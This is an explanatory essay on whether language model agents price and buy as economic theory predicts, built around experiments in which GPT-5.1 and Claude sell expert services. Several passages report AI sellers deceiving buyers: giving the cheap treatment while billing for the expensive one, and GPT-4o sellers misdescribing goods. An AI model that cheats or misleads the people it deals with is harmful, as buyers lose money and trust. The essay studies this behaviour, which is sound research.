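# Do language model agents buy and sell as economic theory predicts?

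## What economic theory predicts for a seller and a buyer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to respond to a prompt, the text a user gives it. Firms and researchers now connect these models to shops and simulated markets, where they act as agents that post prices, haggle and decide whether to buy. Software vendors already offer designs in which a merchant's agent drafts price changes for a human operator to approve, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026).

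Economic theory predicts in some detail what a seller should charge and when a buyer should walk away, provided both understand the rules and want money. A language model may not fit that description, since nobody wrote a profit formula into it and much of what it can do with prices comes from text in which people discuss them. Experimenters therefore put models into small markets with known costs and compare the prices with the theory's predictions. The prices often differ from those predictions. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mispriced expert services in ways the standard model rules out. This section begins with a much simpler market to show what counts as mispricing.

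### Two sellers of the same thing

Two key cutters work side by side in a market, and a woman wants a copy of her door key. Cutting it costs either of them $2. The markup is the price minus that cost, so a key sold for $5 has a markup of $3. The copy is worth $10 to her. She could instead borrow a neighbour's key when she needs one, which is worth $1 to her. That $1 is her outside option, what she gets by staying out of the market, so she will pay at most $9 for the copy. A cutter who sells nothing earns nothing, so his outside option is zero, and theory predicts that he will never sell below $2.

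If there were only one cutter, he would charge $9. At that price the buyer is indifferent, and by the usual convention she buys. Suppose instead that both cutters post a whole-dollar price at the same moment, and she goes to the cheaper one, tossing a coin if they tie. If a cutter expects his rival to charge $9, matching that price earns him the $7 markup half the time, or $3.50 on average. Charging $8 wins him the sale for certain and earns $6. So $8 is his best response, the choice that pays most given what the other does. The best response to $8 is $7, the best response to $7 is $6, and so on down to $4. Undercutting a rival who charges $4 gains him nothing, because matching earns $1 on average and charging $3 also earns $1.

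An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Here it is an equilibrium for both cutters to charge $4, for both to charge $3, or for both to charge $2, but no higher pair of prices is one. Equilibrium prices can be a dollar or two above cost only because the price list is coarse. If the cutters could price in cents, equilibrium prices would be within two cents of cost. Bichler and colleagues cite the general result that each seller in this type of market earns at most the margin of one step on the price list.

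Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who made the argument in 1883. The result is known as a paradox because two sellers are enough to remove nearly all profit. It depends on strong assumptions: the goods must be identical, each seller must be able to serve every buyer at the same cost, and buyers must see both prices.

### Goods that differ

If the first of those assumptions doesn't hold, prices stay above cost. For example, two cafés stand at opposite ends of a street, and each spends $2 to make a cup of coffee. Only some customers will walk the length of the street to save a dollar. Each café sells 8 cups an hour, minus 2 for every dollar it charges, plus 1 for every dollar the other café charges.

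With its own price p and the rival's price r, a café earns (p − 2)(8 − 2p + r) an hour, which is highest when p = 3 + r/4. Both cafés are responding best to each other only when each charges $4. Each then sells 4 cups an hour and makes $8. If one café changed its price while the other stayed at $4, it would make only $6, either by selling 6 cups at a markup of $1 (a price of $3) or 2 cups at a markup of $3 (a price of $5).

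So ordinary competition produces a $2 markup here. The economist Milliou explains in lecture notes that prices and profits rise the more the two products differ, because a price cut then draws fewer customers away from the rival. To judge from a markup whether sellers are competing, one therefore first has to work out the equilibrium for that market.

The cafés could do better together. If both charged $5, each would sell 3 cups and make $9, the most they can earn at a common price. That is the joint monopoly price. Prices above the equilibrium of the game played once, here anything above $4, go by the name supracompetitive. The trouble for the cafés shows up in what one of them earns per hour:

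| | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Café charges $4 | $8 | $10 |
| Café charges $5 | $6 | $9 |

Whatever the rival does, $4 pays more. If the cafés meet only once, theory predicts $4.

### How often they meet

Suppose now that the cafés set prices once an hour for exactly sixteen hours, and both know it. The standard argument, called backward induction, predicts that both will charge $4 every hour, just as they would if they met only once. In the sixteenth hour, there is no later hour in which to retaliate against a price cut, so both charge $4. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the fifteenth hour will affect the sixteenth, and they charge $4 in the fifteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, so the threat of retaliation in the afternoon can't keep prices at $5 in the morning.

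Few people find that a convincing forecast. The textbook case, which Rasmusen (2005) works through in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, is a chain store facing a potential rival in each of twenty towns. Backward induction predicts that the store will give way in every town, even though it seems obvious that it should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning" and thought that explaining human play would require a theory of limited rationality.

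The backward argument also fails in a long game if the players have a small doubt about each other, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If each café thinks there is a slight chance that the other is the sort that keeps to $5 until provoked, a reputation for being that sort becomes worth having. The argument requires the players to be certain about each other, and language model agents may well not be.

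Take away the last hour and the prediction changes completely. Say that the cafés, like the key cutters, price in whole dollars, and that after every hour there is a chance δ that the street stays open for another. Each café follows a simple rule: charge $5 until somebody charges less, then charge $4 for good. A café that keeps to the rule makes $9 an hour. One that cuts to $4, the most profitable whole-dollar cut, makes $10 once and $8 an hour from then on, so it gains a dollar now and loses a dollar in every later hour. Keeping to the rule pays if

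9/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 8δ/(1 − δ), which works out as δ ≥ 1/2.

So with an even chance of another hour, $5 is an equilibrium, and the cafés can reach it without an agreement. This is a problem for US law, which has tried for more than a century to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers (Quanta Magazine, *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025).

Charging $4 forever is also an equilibrium, as are many patterns in between and some that are worse for the cafés than $4. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them can be an equilibrium of the endless game. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to say that some behaviour arises in equilibrium in such a game, since nearly any behaviour does. Bichler and colleagues call the folk theorem a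 theory of existence and not of selection, because it doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs. The price that emerges depends on how the sellers adjust to one another, which takes an experiment to find out.

The prediction depends on small details of the rules. Rasmusen explains that a game with a constant chance of ending each round works like an endless game, because the future looks the same however long play has lasted. This does not hold for a game that ends at an unknown time before a fixed deadline, because the time left keeps shrinking. When a prompt tells an agent that there will be sixteen rounds, backward induction gives the benchmark.

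### Services the buyer cannot judge

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers already know the quality of petrol, can judge clothes by inspecting them in the shop, and have to drink wine to judge it. With a credence good, the buyer cannot tell the quality even afterwards. Car repairs are the usual example, and others are medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. The seller (called the expert in this literature) finds out what the buyer (the consumer) needs and then supplies it.

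That leaves room for three kinds of cheating. The seller can do too little (under-treatment), do more than the problem needs (over-treatment), or do the small job and bill for the big one (overcharging). The driver can detect only under-treatment, because the car still won't start. If the car runs again, the driver doesn't know whether it needed the new part, and sometimes doesn't know whether the part was installed. According to a US Department of Transportation survey cited in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

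Their main theoretical result is that a buyer can sometimes infer from the prices which service the seller will provide. For example, suppose an adjustment costs a garage $50 to carry out and a replacement costs it $200. Half of the cars need the replacement, and a working car is worth $500 to its owner. The garage charges $90 for the adjustment, a markup of $40. If it charges $300 for the replacement, the markup is $100, and a garage that wants to maximize profit replaces the part in every car. At $220, the markup is only $20, so the garage adjusts every car and leaves half of them broken. At $240, both markups are $40, so the garage has no financial reason to choose the wrong repair.

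An owner who works this through expects to gain $200 at the first garage, $160 at the second and $335 at the third. The second garage is the worst choice, but an owner who compares prices and ignores markups will pick it because its prices are the lowest.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competing sellers therefore all end up with equal markups, which competition then pushes down to zero. They suggest that garages that charge for standard job times at one hourly rate may be doing something similar. But the result depends on several assumptions. The buyer must go through with the repair once the garage has diagnosed the problem. She must also be able to see which job the garage did, a condition called verifiability, which a mechanic can meet by handing over the old part. Without verifiability, the garage does the $50 job and charges for the $200 one, so only the higher price matters. (A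 liability rule, which requires the seller to solve the problem, prevents under-treatment but not overcharging.) The buyer must know the seller's costs, which the two economists admit is "a very strong assumption". And she must believe that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. The economists assume this outright because without it there are other equilibria, in which buyers expect sellers with equal markups to cheat them.

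### How a language model takes part

The idea of putting language models through economics experiments owes much to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, by Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023). They named the simulated participant *homo silicus*, after the *homo economicus* of theory, and gave it money, information and preferences by writing them into the prompt. They wanted to learn about people cheaply, and they say that studying the models themselves is a different project. The market experiments adopted their technique to study the models.

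One study had models play games in which one player chooses how much each side gets. Models told to care only about equity chose the equal split, those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and those told to be selfish took the most for themselves. With no instruction, some models chose the largest total and others leaned towards selfishness, so leaving the preference out of the prompt does not make an agent neutral.

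Erlei and Meub used a fairly typical set-up. Each agent reads instructions for its role and answers comprehension questions. The instructions use "Player A" for the seller and "Player B" for the buyer to keep the wording morally neutral. A further line, the objective prompt, tells the agent what to care about: its own payoff, the total payoff of both sides, or fairness ("You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B"). One version omits this line. The sellers then set their prices, and the buyers see all the prices and either choose a seller or stay out. Ordinary program code calculates the payoffs.

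In this set-up the model has no memory of earlier questions. For an agent to react to earlier rounds, the experimenter has to include them in the prompt and choose what that history contains. Erlei and Meub showed each agent its own past choices and results. Bichler and colleagues showed some pricing agents the raw list of past prices, including the rival's, and had them name one price every round. Other agents got a summary and their own earlier notes, and every 25 rounds they gave a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. Bichler and colleagues found that these design choices can determine whether prices stay high. A result therefore applies to the combination of a model, its prompt, its history and its reply format.

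Because models usually answer with some randomness, experimenters run the same market many times. Erlei and Meub ran 50 markets for each one-round condition and 15 for each sixteen-round condition. But 50 runs of a model are not like a sample of 50 different people. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a price rise was fair, repeating the question 100 times for each combination of price and political outlook they tried. In about half of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 100 times.

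### What to compare the results with

Studies compare these agents against three standards: the equilibrium prediction, what people do in the same market, and efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market realises. The studies do not always distinguish between these standards.

The key cutter example shows that a sale can be fully efficient at a price far from equilibrium. The copy is worth $10, costs $2 to make and replaces an arrangement worth $1, so a sale creates $7 of gain at any price. At $9, which is far above the equilibrium, the cutter takes all the gain, and at $1 the cutter loses a dollar. Both sales are fully efficient, so high efficiency is not evidence that the agents priced sensibly. An equilibrium can also be wasteful when buyers of a credence good have no protection, and sellers who depart from it by being honest then improve the market.

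Human behaviour is another benchmark for agents, because people often miss the equilibrium too. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck tested what human sellers of credence goods cared about in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, and fewer than a quarter fitted the standard assumption. Most of the others behaved as if they wanted a large total payoff or disliked unequal payoffs, and a few were spiteful. An agent that departs from theory may do so in the same direction as people, or in one that no human seller would take.

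A departure from a prediction also needs careful interpretation, because the prediction assumes particular preferences, beliefs about the other side and information. The game theorist Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argued that experimenters who report violations of equilibrium have usually rejected only the combination of equilibrium and these assumptions. If a cutter sells the key at a loss for $1, we can't tell from the price alone whether he cares about the buyer, misread his costs, got the sum wrong or thinks the loss will bring her back tomorrow.

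With language models, an experimenter can change these things one at a time by rewriting the objective or adding information. In Erlei and Meub's study, GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation there. But a model may follow the objective in its prompt only loosely. Agreement with theory is ambiguous too, because models trained on a great deal of published economics may repeat memorised results. Horton and colleagues warn of this, and checked for it by rewording their own scenarios and translating them into ten languages.

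## How language model sellers choose prices and markups in markets for expert services

Erlei and Meub used almost the same market that Dulleck and colleagues had designed for a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Its numbers are small enough that a reader can calculate by hand what a seller should charge.

Four sellers face four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and she doesn't know which. A seller can provide a big treatment, which costs him 6 and solves either problem, or a small treatment, which costs him 2 and solves only a small problem. The buyer gets 10 if her problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and she pays the seller's price either way.

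Each seller first posts two whole-number prices between 1 and 11, written here as {small, big}. The big price can't be lower than the small price. The buyers see all four pairs, and each either picks a seller or stays out and takes 1.6. A buyer who picks a seller must accept his treatment and his bill. The seller learns for free, and without error, which problem she has. He can serve all four buyers, and he earns zero if none pick him.

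Solving a small problem the cheap way creates a gain of 8 (the 10 it is worth minus the cost of 2), and solving a big one creates a gain of 4. The average is 6 per buyer, so with four buyers, the eight participants can earn at most 24 in total. If every buyer stays out of the market, they earn 6.4 in total.

### What a selfish seller should charge

The standard model assumes that everybody cares only about their own money and knows that everybody else does too. Suppose first that no rule restrains the seller. The small treatment costs him less and he can bill for either one, so he gives every buyer the small treatment and charges her for the big one. He never charges the price of the small treatment, so it can be anything.

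A buyer who understands this expects a cure half the time. Going to him is therefore worth 5 minus the big price, which beats her 1.6 only if the big price is 3 or less. At 3 the seller makes 1 on each buyer, and at 2 he makes nothing. The prediction is a big price of 3. Each buyer then expects 2, each seller earns 1 on average, and total income is 12. (As with the key cutters, there is also an equilibrium one step lower, in which the sellers earn nothing. Erlei and Meub use the profitable one.)

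A price of 3 is strange because it is only half of what the big treatment costs to provide. The seller can afford it because he never provides that treatment. The low price doesn't depend on competition, since buyers would refuse to buy at 4 even if the seller had no rivals.

Under verifiability, the buyer sees which treatment she got, and the seller has to charge the price of that treatment. He earns the price of the small treatment minus its cost of 2, or the price of the big treatment minus its cost of 6. He earns the same from either treatment only if the prices, like the costs, differ by 4.

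At {4,7} the gap is 3. The small treatment earns the seller 2 and the big one earns him 1, so a selfish seller gives everybody the small treatment. The buyer can work this out before she picks him, and she expects 5 − 4 = 1. At {2,7} the gap is 5. The small treatment earns nothing and the big one earns 1, so everybody gets the big treatment, and the buyer expects 10 − 7 = 3. At {3,7} the gap is 4 and both treatments earn 1, so the seller has no financial reason to prefer either, and he is assumed to give the buyer the one she needs. She always gets her 10 and pays 3 or 7 with equal probability, so she expects 5.

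No seller can profitably make buyers a better offer than {3,7}. A seller who under-treats everybody could cut the lower of his two prices to 3, but the buyer would still expect only 2. Sellers also can't sustain higher prices. If all four posted {4,8}, each would serve one buyer on average and earn 2, while a seller who cut to {3,7} would get all four buyers and earn 4. So theory predicts {3,7}, honest treatment and a total income of 24.

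A higher price can make an offer better for the buyer, as with the garage's repair prices. If the seller at {4,7} raises the big price to 8, the gap between the two prices grows to 4 and the buyer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 4.

Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but can bill for either treatment. Giving the big treatment for a small problem would cost him an extra 4, so he gives the right treatment but always charges the price of the big one. His costs average 4, and the buyer keeps 10 minus the price. The lowest price that leaves the seller a profit is 5. At that price, buyers expect to earn 5, sellers earn 1 on average, and total income is again 24.

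Dulleck and colleagues also calculated that a seller would charge 8 under liability and {6,10} under verifiability if each buyer could go only to him. Either way, the buyer expects a payoff of 2, just enough for her to enter the market. Comparing GPT-5.1's prices with these monopoly prices helps distinguish a seller who competes weakly from one who has misjudged what buyers will accept.

Their version of the market differed only in paying student sellers 1.6 when no buyers came. With no rule, sharing the buyers at a price of 3 then earns a seller slightly less than sitting the round out. In theory, each student seller therefore posts a big price of 3 with a probability of about 0.84 and otherwise posts one that no buyer would accept. Erlei and Meub set the payment for having no buyers to zero, which gives the simpler prediction of a big price of 3.

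### The prices GPT-5.1 chose with no rule

Erlei and Meub combined the three rules (none, verifiability, liability) with the four objective prompts, which made 12 conditions and 600 one-round markets in all. GPT-5.1 played every role. They prompted it to find a strategy and plan ahead, and reminded it that there would be no future visits.

The table gives the sellers' average price pairs when no rule applied. The last two columns show the payoffs that follow from these prices if the seller selfishly gives the small treatment and bills for the big one, and if the seller treats and bills honestly.

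| Objective prompt | Average prices | Markup on small | Markup on big | Buyer expects from a selfish seller | Buyer expects from an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | {5,7} | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| None stated | {5,8} | 3 | 2 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Fairness | {4,8} | 2 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Total payoff | {2,6} | 0 | 0 | −1 | 6 |

In theory, the big price should be 3, but every average is at least 6. A buyer who expected the seller to act selfishly would lose money in all four conditions.

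Weak competition can't account for this, because even a monopolist would charge 3. The prices would make sense if the sellers could count on buyers to trust them. At {5,7}, for example, an honest seller would leave the buyer with 4, more than the 1.6 she gets by not buying. But buyers had no reason to think a seller was honest. Only the total-payoff sellers attracted any buyers, and the sellers told to care only about their own payoff earned nothing.

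### The prices under verifiability and liability

The markups should matter under verifiability. The fifth column of the next table shows what a buyer should expect if she interprets the markups as the theory recommends. The last column shows what she would get on average from the treatment that sellers in that condition generally intended to give.

| Objective prompt | Average prices | Markup on small | Markup on big | Buyer expects from the markups | Buyer gets from the intended treatment |
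|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | {5,9} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| None stated | {4,7} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | {6,8} | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total payoff | {2,3} | 0 | −3 | 3 | 7.5 |

Only the own-payoff sellers posted equal markups, and theirs were three times the predicted size. They charged {5,9}, which is closer to the monopoly prices of {6,10} than to the predicted {3,7}. In the other conditions, the gap between the two prices was too small for equal markups, which gave sellers a financial incentive to under-treat.

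The total-payoff sellers' prices are the hardest to explain. With no rule they averaged {2,6}, which happens to have equal markups at a time when equal markups do nothing for the buyer. Under verifiability, {2,6} would have promised her honest treatment and an expected payoff of 6. Here the sellers averaged {2,3} instead. Cutting the big price from 6 to 3 looks generous, but it means that the big treatment loses the seller 3 each time. A buyer who reasons from the markups concludes that she will get the small treatment whatever her problem is, and her expected payoff falls from 6 to 3. (Why a seller would offer to work at a loss is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

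Under liability, average prices were {8,8} for own payoff and for no stated objective, {6,8} for fairness and {2,6} for total payoff. Theory predicts a big price of 5. The first two conditions match the monopoly price exactly, even though each seller had three competitors. A seller at {8,8} makes an average of 4 per buyer, compared with a predicted 1. Every one of these offers still leaves the buyer at least 2, so the mispricing changed how the total payoff was divided but didn't reduce it.

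The sellers' mistake depends on the rule. With liability, GPT-5.1 under a selfish prompt priced like a monopolist instead of undercutting its rivals. With no rule, it charged more than twice what a monopolist could get, which suggests that it failed to work out what the buyer would conclude about the seller.

These are averages, which Erlei and Meub give as whole numbers. An average of {5,9} doesn't prove that each seller posted equal markups, since a mixture of {4,9} and {6,9} can have the same average.

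### What the sellers intended to do

Erlei and Meub recorded the treatment and the bill that each seller intended, so their results on fraud include markets where no buyer came. With no rule, sellers with the own-payoff prompt and sellers with no stated objective always intended to give the small treatment and charge the big price. The fairness and total-payoff prompts nearly eliminated this behavior. The pattern was much the same under verifiability, although sellers could no longer overcharge. Under liability, sellers without a prompt to care about others still overcharged where they could. At {8,8}, this doesn't affect the buyer, who pays 8 whichever treatment is on the bill.

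Theory predicts this fraud by the own-payoff sellers. A seller who has been told to care only about his own payoff, and who will never see the buyer again, should cheat her when that raises his payoff. GPT-5.1 cheated as predicted in this role, but it set the wrong prices. A seller who is going to cheat has to set a price for buyers who expect cheating, which is 3 when there is no rule. To find that price, he must first work out what he will do once a buyer has come to him, then what she will expect, and then choose what to post.

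The same fraud is more surprising from sellers with no stated objective, since nobody had told them to be selfish. But their prompt wasn't entirely neutral. It included the words "You are not legally obligated to solve the problem," which applied to any buyer who came. Those words could have acted as a hint, and testing a prompt without them would show how much of the default dishonesty depends on the wording.

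Language models also sell dishonestly in other markets. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sellers advertise goods at fixed prices to buyers who couldn't see the goods' quality. The sellers misdescribed the goods when buyers' ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when a false claim could cost them a deposit.

At prices of {5,9}, the own-payoff sellers earned 3 from either treatment, so they gained nothing by cheating, but fraud was still widespread. Selfishness is consistent with either choice, but the theory also assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating is honest, and GPT-5.1 generally wasn't. A buyer who trusted the equal markups would have expected 3 and received 0.

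The assumption can easily fail with people too. When a seller earns the same from either treatment, even a slight liking or dislike for the buyer can decide which one the seller provides. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that such differences between sellers may explain why equal markups work less well than predicted in human experiments. It is unclear what determined GPT-5.1's choice. The small treatment costs less to provide, and a model that has learned to associate profit with low cost might choose it without comparing the markups.

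With the fairness and total-payoff prompts, the error was the opposite, because the markups pointed to under-treatment but the sellers treated buyers honestly. A buyer who read the markups correctly would therefore have been wrong about the seller in three of the four verifiability conditions. The exception was the condition with no stated objective, where the small treatment paid sellers more and they generally gave it.

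### What a fair price would be

The fairness prices fit theory much better when the theory allows for sellers who care about others. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, derived the prices a seller would post if he wanted the same payoff as his buyer and she knew it. For a small problem, he earns the small price minus 2 and she keeps 10 minus the small price. These payoffs are equal at a price of 6, which gives each of them 4. For a big problem, the equal-payoff price is 8, which gives each of them 2. The fair pair is therefore {6,8}, with honest treatment and an average payoff of 3 for each side.

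GPT-5.1 averaged exactly {6,8} under both verifiability and liability when its prompt told it to care only about fairness, so it can evidently solve a pricing problem of this size. But it can split a known gain equally by looking at one sale at a time, whereas finding the selfish price requires predicting how a suspicious buyer will react. {6,8} also works only if the buyer knows what the seller cares about. Under verifiability, a buyer who assumes the seller is an ordinary profit-seeker will stay away, because the markup is 4 on the small treatment and only 2 on the big one.

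With no rule, the fairness sellers set average prices of {4,8}, and Erlei and Meub found that some of them over-treated buyers. The payoffs at these prices may explain why. If a buyer has a small problem, honest treatment gives the seller 2 and the buyer 6. Providing the small treatment but billing for the big one gives the seller 6 and the buyer 2. Providing the unnecessary big treatment and charging 8 for it gives each of them 2. A seller that cares only about equality would therefore over-treat, even though this lowers their combined payoff from 8 to 4.

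A seller who cares about the total payoff can charge any price as long as buyers come and he treats them correctly, because the price only moves money between buyer and seller. Erlei shows that if buyers knew his objective, they would trust him to treat them correctly, though not to bill them honestly. With no rule, competition would then bring his big price to 5, as under liability. GPT-5.1's {2,6} is close to that, but it depends on a reputation for good intentions, which a seller can't earn in a one-round market.

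### An earlier model in the same market

Erlei had already run the one-round market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, using 40 markets per condition and nearly the same prompts. He chose Claude because the other models he tried, including GPT-4o and several Llama models, had trouble following the game. Comparing the two sets of prices can separate pricing patterns that both models share from those specific to GPT-5.1.

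| Objective prompt | No rule: GPT-5.1 | No rule: Claude | Verifiability: GPT-5.1 | Verifiability: Claude | Liability: GPT-5.1 | Liability: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | {5,7} | {5,8} | {5,9} | {5,5} | {8,8} | {4,7} |
| None stated | {5,8} | {4,5} | {4,7} | {4,7} | {8,8} | {5,7} |
| Fairness | {4,8} | {6,8} | {6,8} | {5,5} | {6,8} | {4,8} |
| Total payoff | {2,6} | {4,8} | {2,3} | {4,8} | {2,6} | {4,8} |

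The two models agree in only one of the twelve cells. They make the same broad error, since neither came down to a big price of 3 with no rule or to {3,7} under verifiability, but their choices otherwise show little pattern. Under verifiability, GPT-5.1 posted equal markups when told to be selfish, and Claude did so when told to maximise the total payoff. In the total-payoff condition, only GPT-5.1 priced below cost, while Claude kept a markup of 2 on both treatments.

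Fraud was more consistent. Claude also cheated buyers under the own-payoff prompt and when it had no stated objective. With no rule in place, it was mostly honest when told to care about fairness or the total payoff. There were two exceptions to this honesty, both with a rule in place. As a fairness seller under verifiability, Claude under-treated about half of the buyers with big problems. Its own prices had left it no fair option, since at {5,5} the right treatment gives the buyer 5 and the seller -1, while the wrong one gives the buyer -5 and the seller 3. As a total-payoff seller under liability, it overcharged 92% of the time, which doesn't conflict with its objective because overcharging leaves the total unchanged.

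Erlei notes that the wording of a prompt could change Claude's prices but made little difference to its treatment and billing. In one experiment, he told the selfish version of Claude that its buyers were human and that it was earning money for a real person. Its prices changed from {5,8} to {3,5} with no rule and from {5,5} to {4,7} under verifiability, but it gave the small treatment throughout. The exact price pairs in these studies therefore deserve less weight than the evidence of fraud, since another model or an added paragraph in the prompt might well produce different prices.

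He also gave Claude examples to learn from. With 300 records from simulated markets between language models in its prompt, Claude posted {4,4} under verifiability, from which an attentive buyer can infer that she will get the small treatment. With 300 records of human buyers choosing among human sellers' prices, it posted {4,8}, raising its usual big price by one and making the markups equal. Claude may simply have copied the human sellers, who often set equal markups. Equal markups are supposed to go with honest treatment, but Claude still gave every buyer the small treatment, so a buyer who trusted the markups expected a payoff of 4 and got 1.

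## How language model buyers decide whether to trust a seller

In Erlei and Meub's simulated market, each buyer either chooses one of four sellers or stays out and receives a payoff of 1.6.

### How a buyer should decide

In the standard model, the buyer predicts what each seller will do, calculates what that is worth to her, and compares the best offer with 1.6. She needs to study the markups only under verifiability.

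Suppose that under verifiability one seller posts {4,6} and another posts {3,8}. The buyer should choose the {3,8} seller. His markup is higher on the big treatment, which makes his offer worth 2 to her. The {4,6} seller's markup is higher on the small treatment, so his offer is worth only 1, although his prices are lower on average and he would be the better choice if both sellers were honest. If {4,6} were the only offer, she should stay out.

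### Who entered the one-round markets

Under liability, every GPT-5.1 buyer picked a seller. Theory predicts this, because even a buyer who pays 8 for a guaranteed cure keeps 2. In each of the other eight conditions, either no buyers or nearly all of them picked a seller.

The last column of the table shows how likely it must be that a seller is honest for entering to be worth at least 1.6 to the buyer. The calculation uses the average prices and assumes that a dishonest seller always gives the small treatment and overcharges if he can.

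| Rule | Sellers' objective | Average prices | Buyer's expected payoff in theory | Buyers who entered | Chance of honesty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Own payoff | {5,7} | −2 | None | 60% |
| None | None stated | {5,8} | −3 | None | 71% |
| None | Fairness | {4,8} | −3 | None | 66% |
| None | Total payoff | {2,6} | −1 | Nearly all | 37% |
| Verifiability | Own payoff | {5,9} | 3 | None | 53% |
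| Verifiability | None stated | {4,7} | 1 | All | 17% |
| Verifiability | Fairness | {6,8} | −1 | None | 65% |
| Verifiability | Total payoff | {2,3} | 3 | All | 0% |

Counting the four liability conditions, the buyers did what theory predicts at these prices in nine of the twelve conditions. In the first three rows, the market broke down because the sellers asked prices that a careful buyer would also have refused.

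Two of the three exceptions occur under verifiability. At {5,9}, a buyer who trusts the seller because the markups are equal expects a payoff of 3, nearly twice what she gets by staying out, yet none of the 200 buyers entered. All 200 entered at {4,7}, where the markups favour the small treatment and a buyer should expect only 1. They would have done better by staying out, because these sellers generally gave the small treatment.

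The other exception is the market with no rule and total-payoff sellers. At prices of {2,6}, a buyer who expected sellers to be selfish would have expected to lose 1 by entering. Nearly all buyers entered, and they earned about 6 on average because the sellers treated them honestly. Erlei and Meub don't report telling buyers the sellers' objectives, so the buyers seem to have had little information except the low prices.

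### Low prices or distrust

Erlei and Meub offer two explanations. Buyers may look at how high the prices are and ignore the markups. They may also distrust a seller even when the seller would gain nothing by cheating, which is how Erlei and Meub explain the empty market at {5,9}.

The price explanation fits the table well. Without liability, buyers entered whenever the two prices averaged 5.5 or less and stayed out whenever they averaged 6 or more. But under liability they entered at {8,8}, so they can't have applied the same price limit everywhere. They evidently accepted a higher price because the cure was guaranteed.

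Distrust is a good explanation for staying out at {5,9}, where the seller gains nothing by cheating. The buyer expects 0 if the seller always gives the small treatment and 1 if he always gives the big one, so entering beats staying out only if he treats her honestly. These sellers planned to give the small treatment, so the suspicious buyers were right. However, distrust can't explain why every buyer entered at {4,7}, where the seller does gain by cheating, because a buyer who doubts a seller with no reason to cheat should doubt him more when he has one.

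The two explanations work better together. Suppose a buyer follows the standard model, except that she ignores markups when judging whether a seller will cheat and gives every seller the same chance of being honest. At {5,9}, she gets 3 from an honest seller and 0 from a dishonest one, so she enters only if that chance is at least 53%. At {4,7}, she gets 4.5 or 1, so a 17% chance is enough. If she puts the chance anywhere between 37% and 53%, she makes the same choice as the GPT-5.1 buyers in all twelve conditions. She is suspicious of sellers, and she accepts low prices because they compensate her for the risk.

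This rule is a reconstruction from a dozen rounded averages, and a different rule could fit them too. The averages also don't show which offers individual buyers saw. A buyer needs only one good offer out of four, so a single seller at {3,7} could justify entering a market that averaged {4,7}. And if the {5,9} average came from a mixture of {4,9} and {6,9}, theory predicts that buyers would refuse both. Erlei and Meub published the agents' individual answers and comments, which would allow a closer check. A more direct test would be to tell buyers that sellers with equal markups always treat honestly. If distrust kept buyers out at {5,9}, they should then enter.

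At {4,7}, these buyers lost little by ignoring the markups, getting 1 instead of 1.6. Refusing the fairness sellers at {6,8} under verifiability led to a larger loss. Nearly all of those sellers were honest, so each buyer got 1.6 instead of about 3, and the sellers earned nothing instead of about 3 per buyer.

### Why hidden quality can destroy a market

A buyer of expert services may never learn that the seller cheated her. In many other markets, she finds out only after paying. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this delay can be enough to destroy a market. His main example was used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a lemon (a bad car) but the buyer does not.

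The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the work behind Akerlof's Nobel prize, simplifies his argument to cars of two qualities. Suppose a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But if half of the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell them apart, a buyer will pay at most $7,000, the average of $10,000 and $4,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers can work this out, so they assume that any car on offer is a lemon and pay no more than $4,000. If only a quarter of the cars were lemons, buyers would pay up to $8,500, and good cars could still sell.

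With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, and the owners' values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, say $20,000. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Their cars are worth $5,000 to them on average, and therefore $7,500 to a buyer, who won't pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the best of those cars stop selling, and the average car on sale is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

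Akerlof concluded that dishonesty does more harm by driving away honest business than by cheating buyers. But the market in his model collapses only if buyers are wary. Gullible buyers would keep it open by continuing to overpay.

### Agents buying used cars

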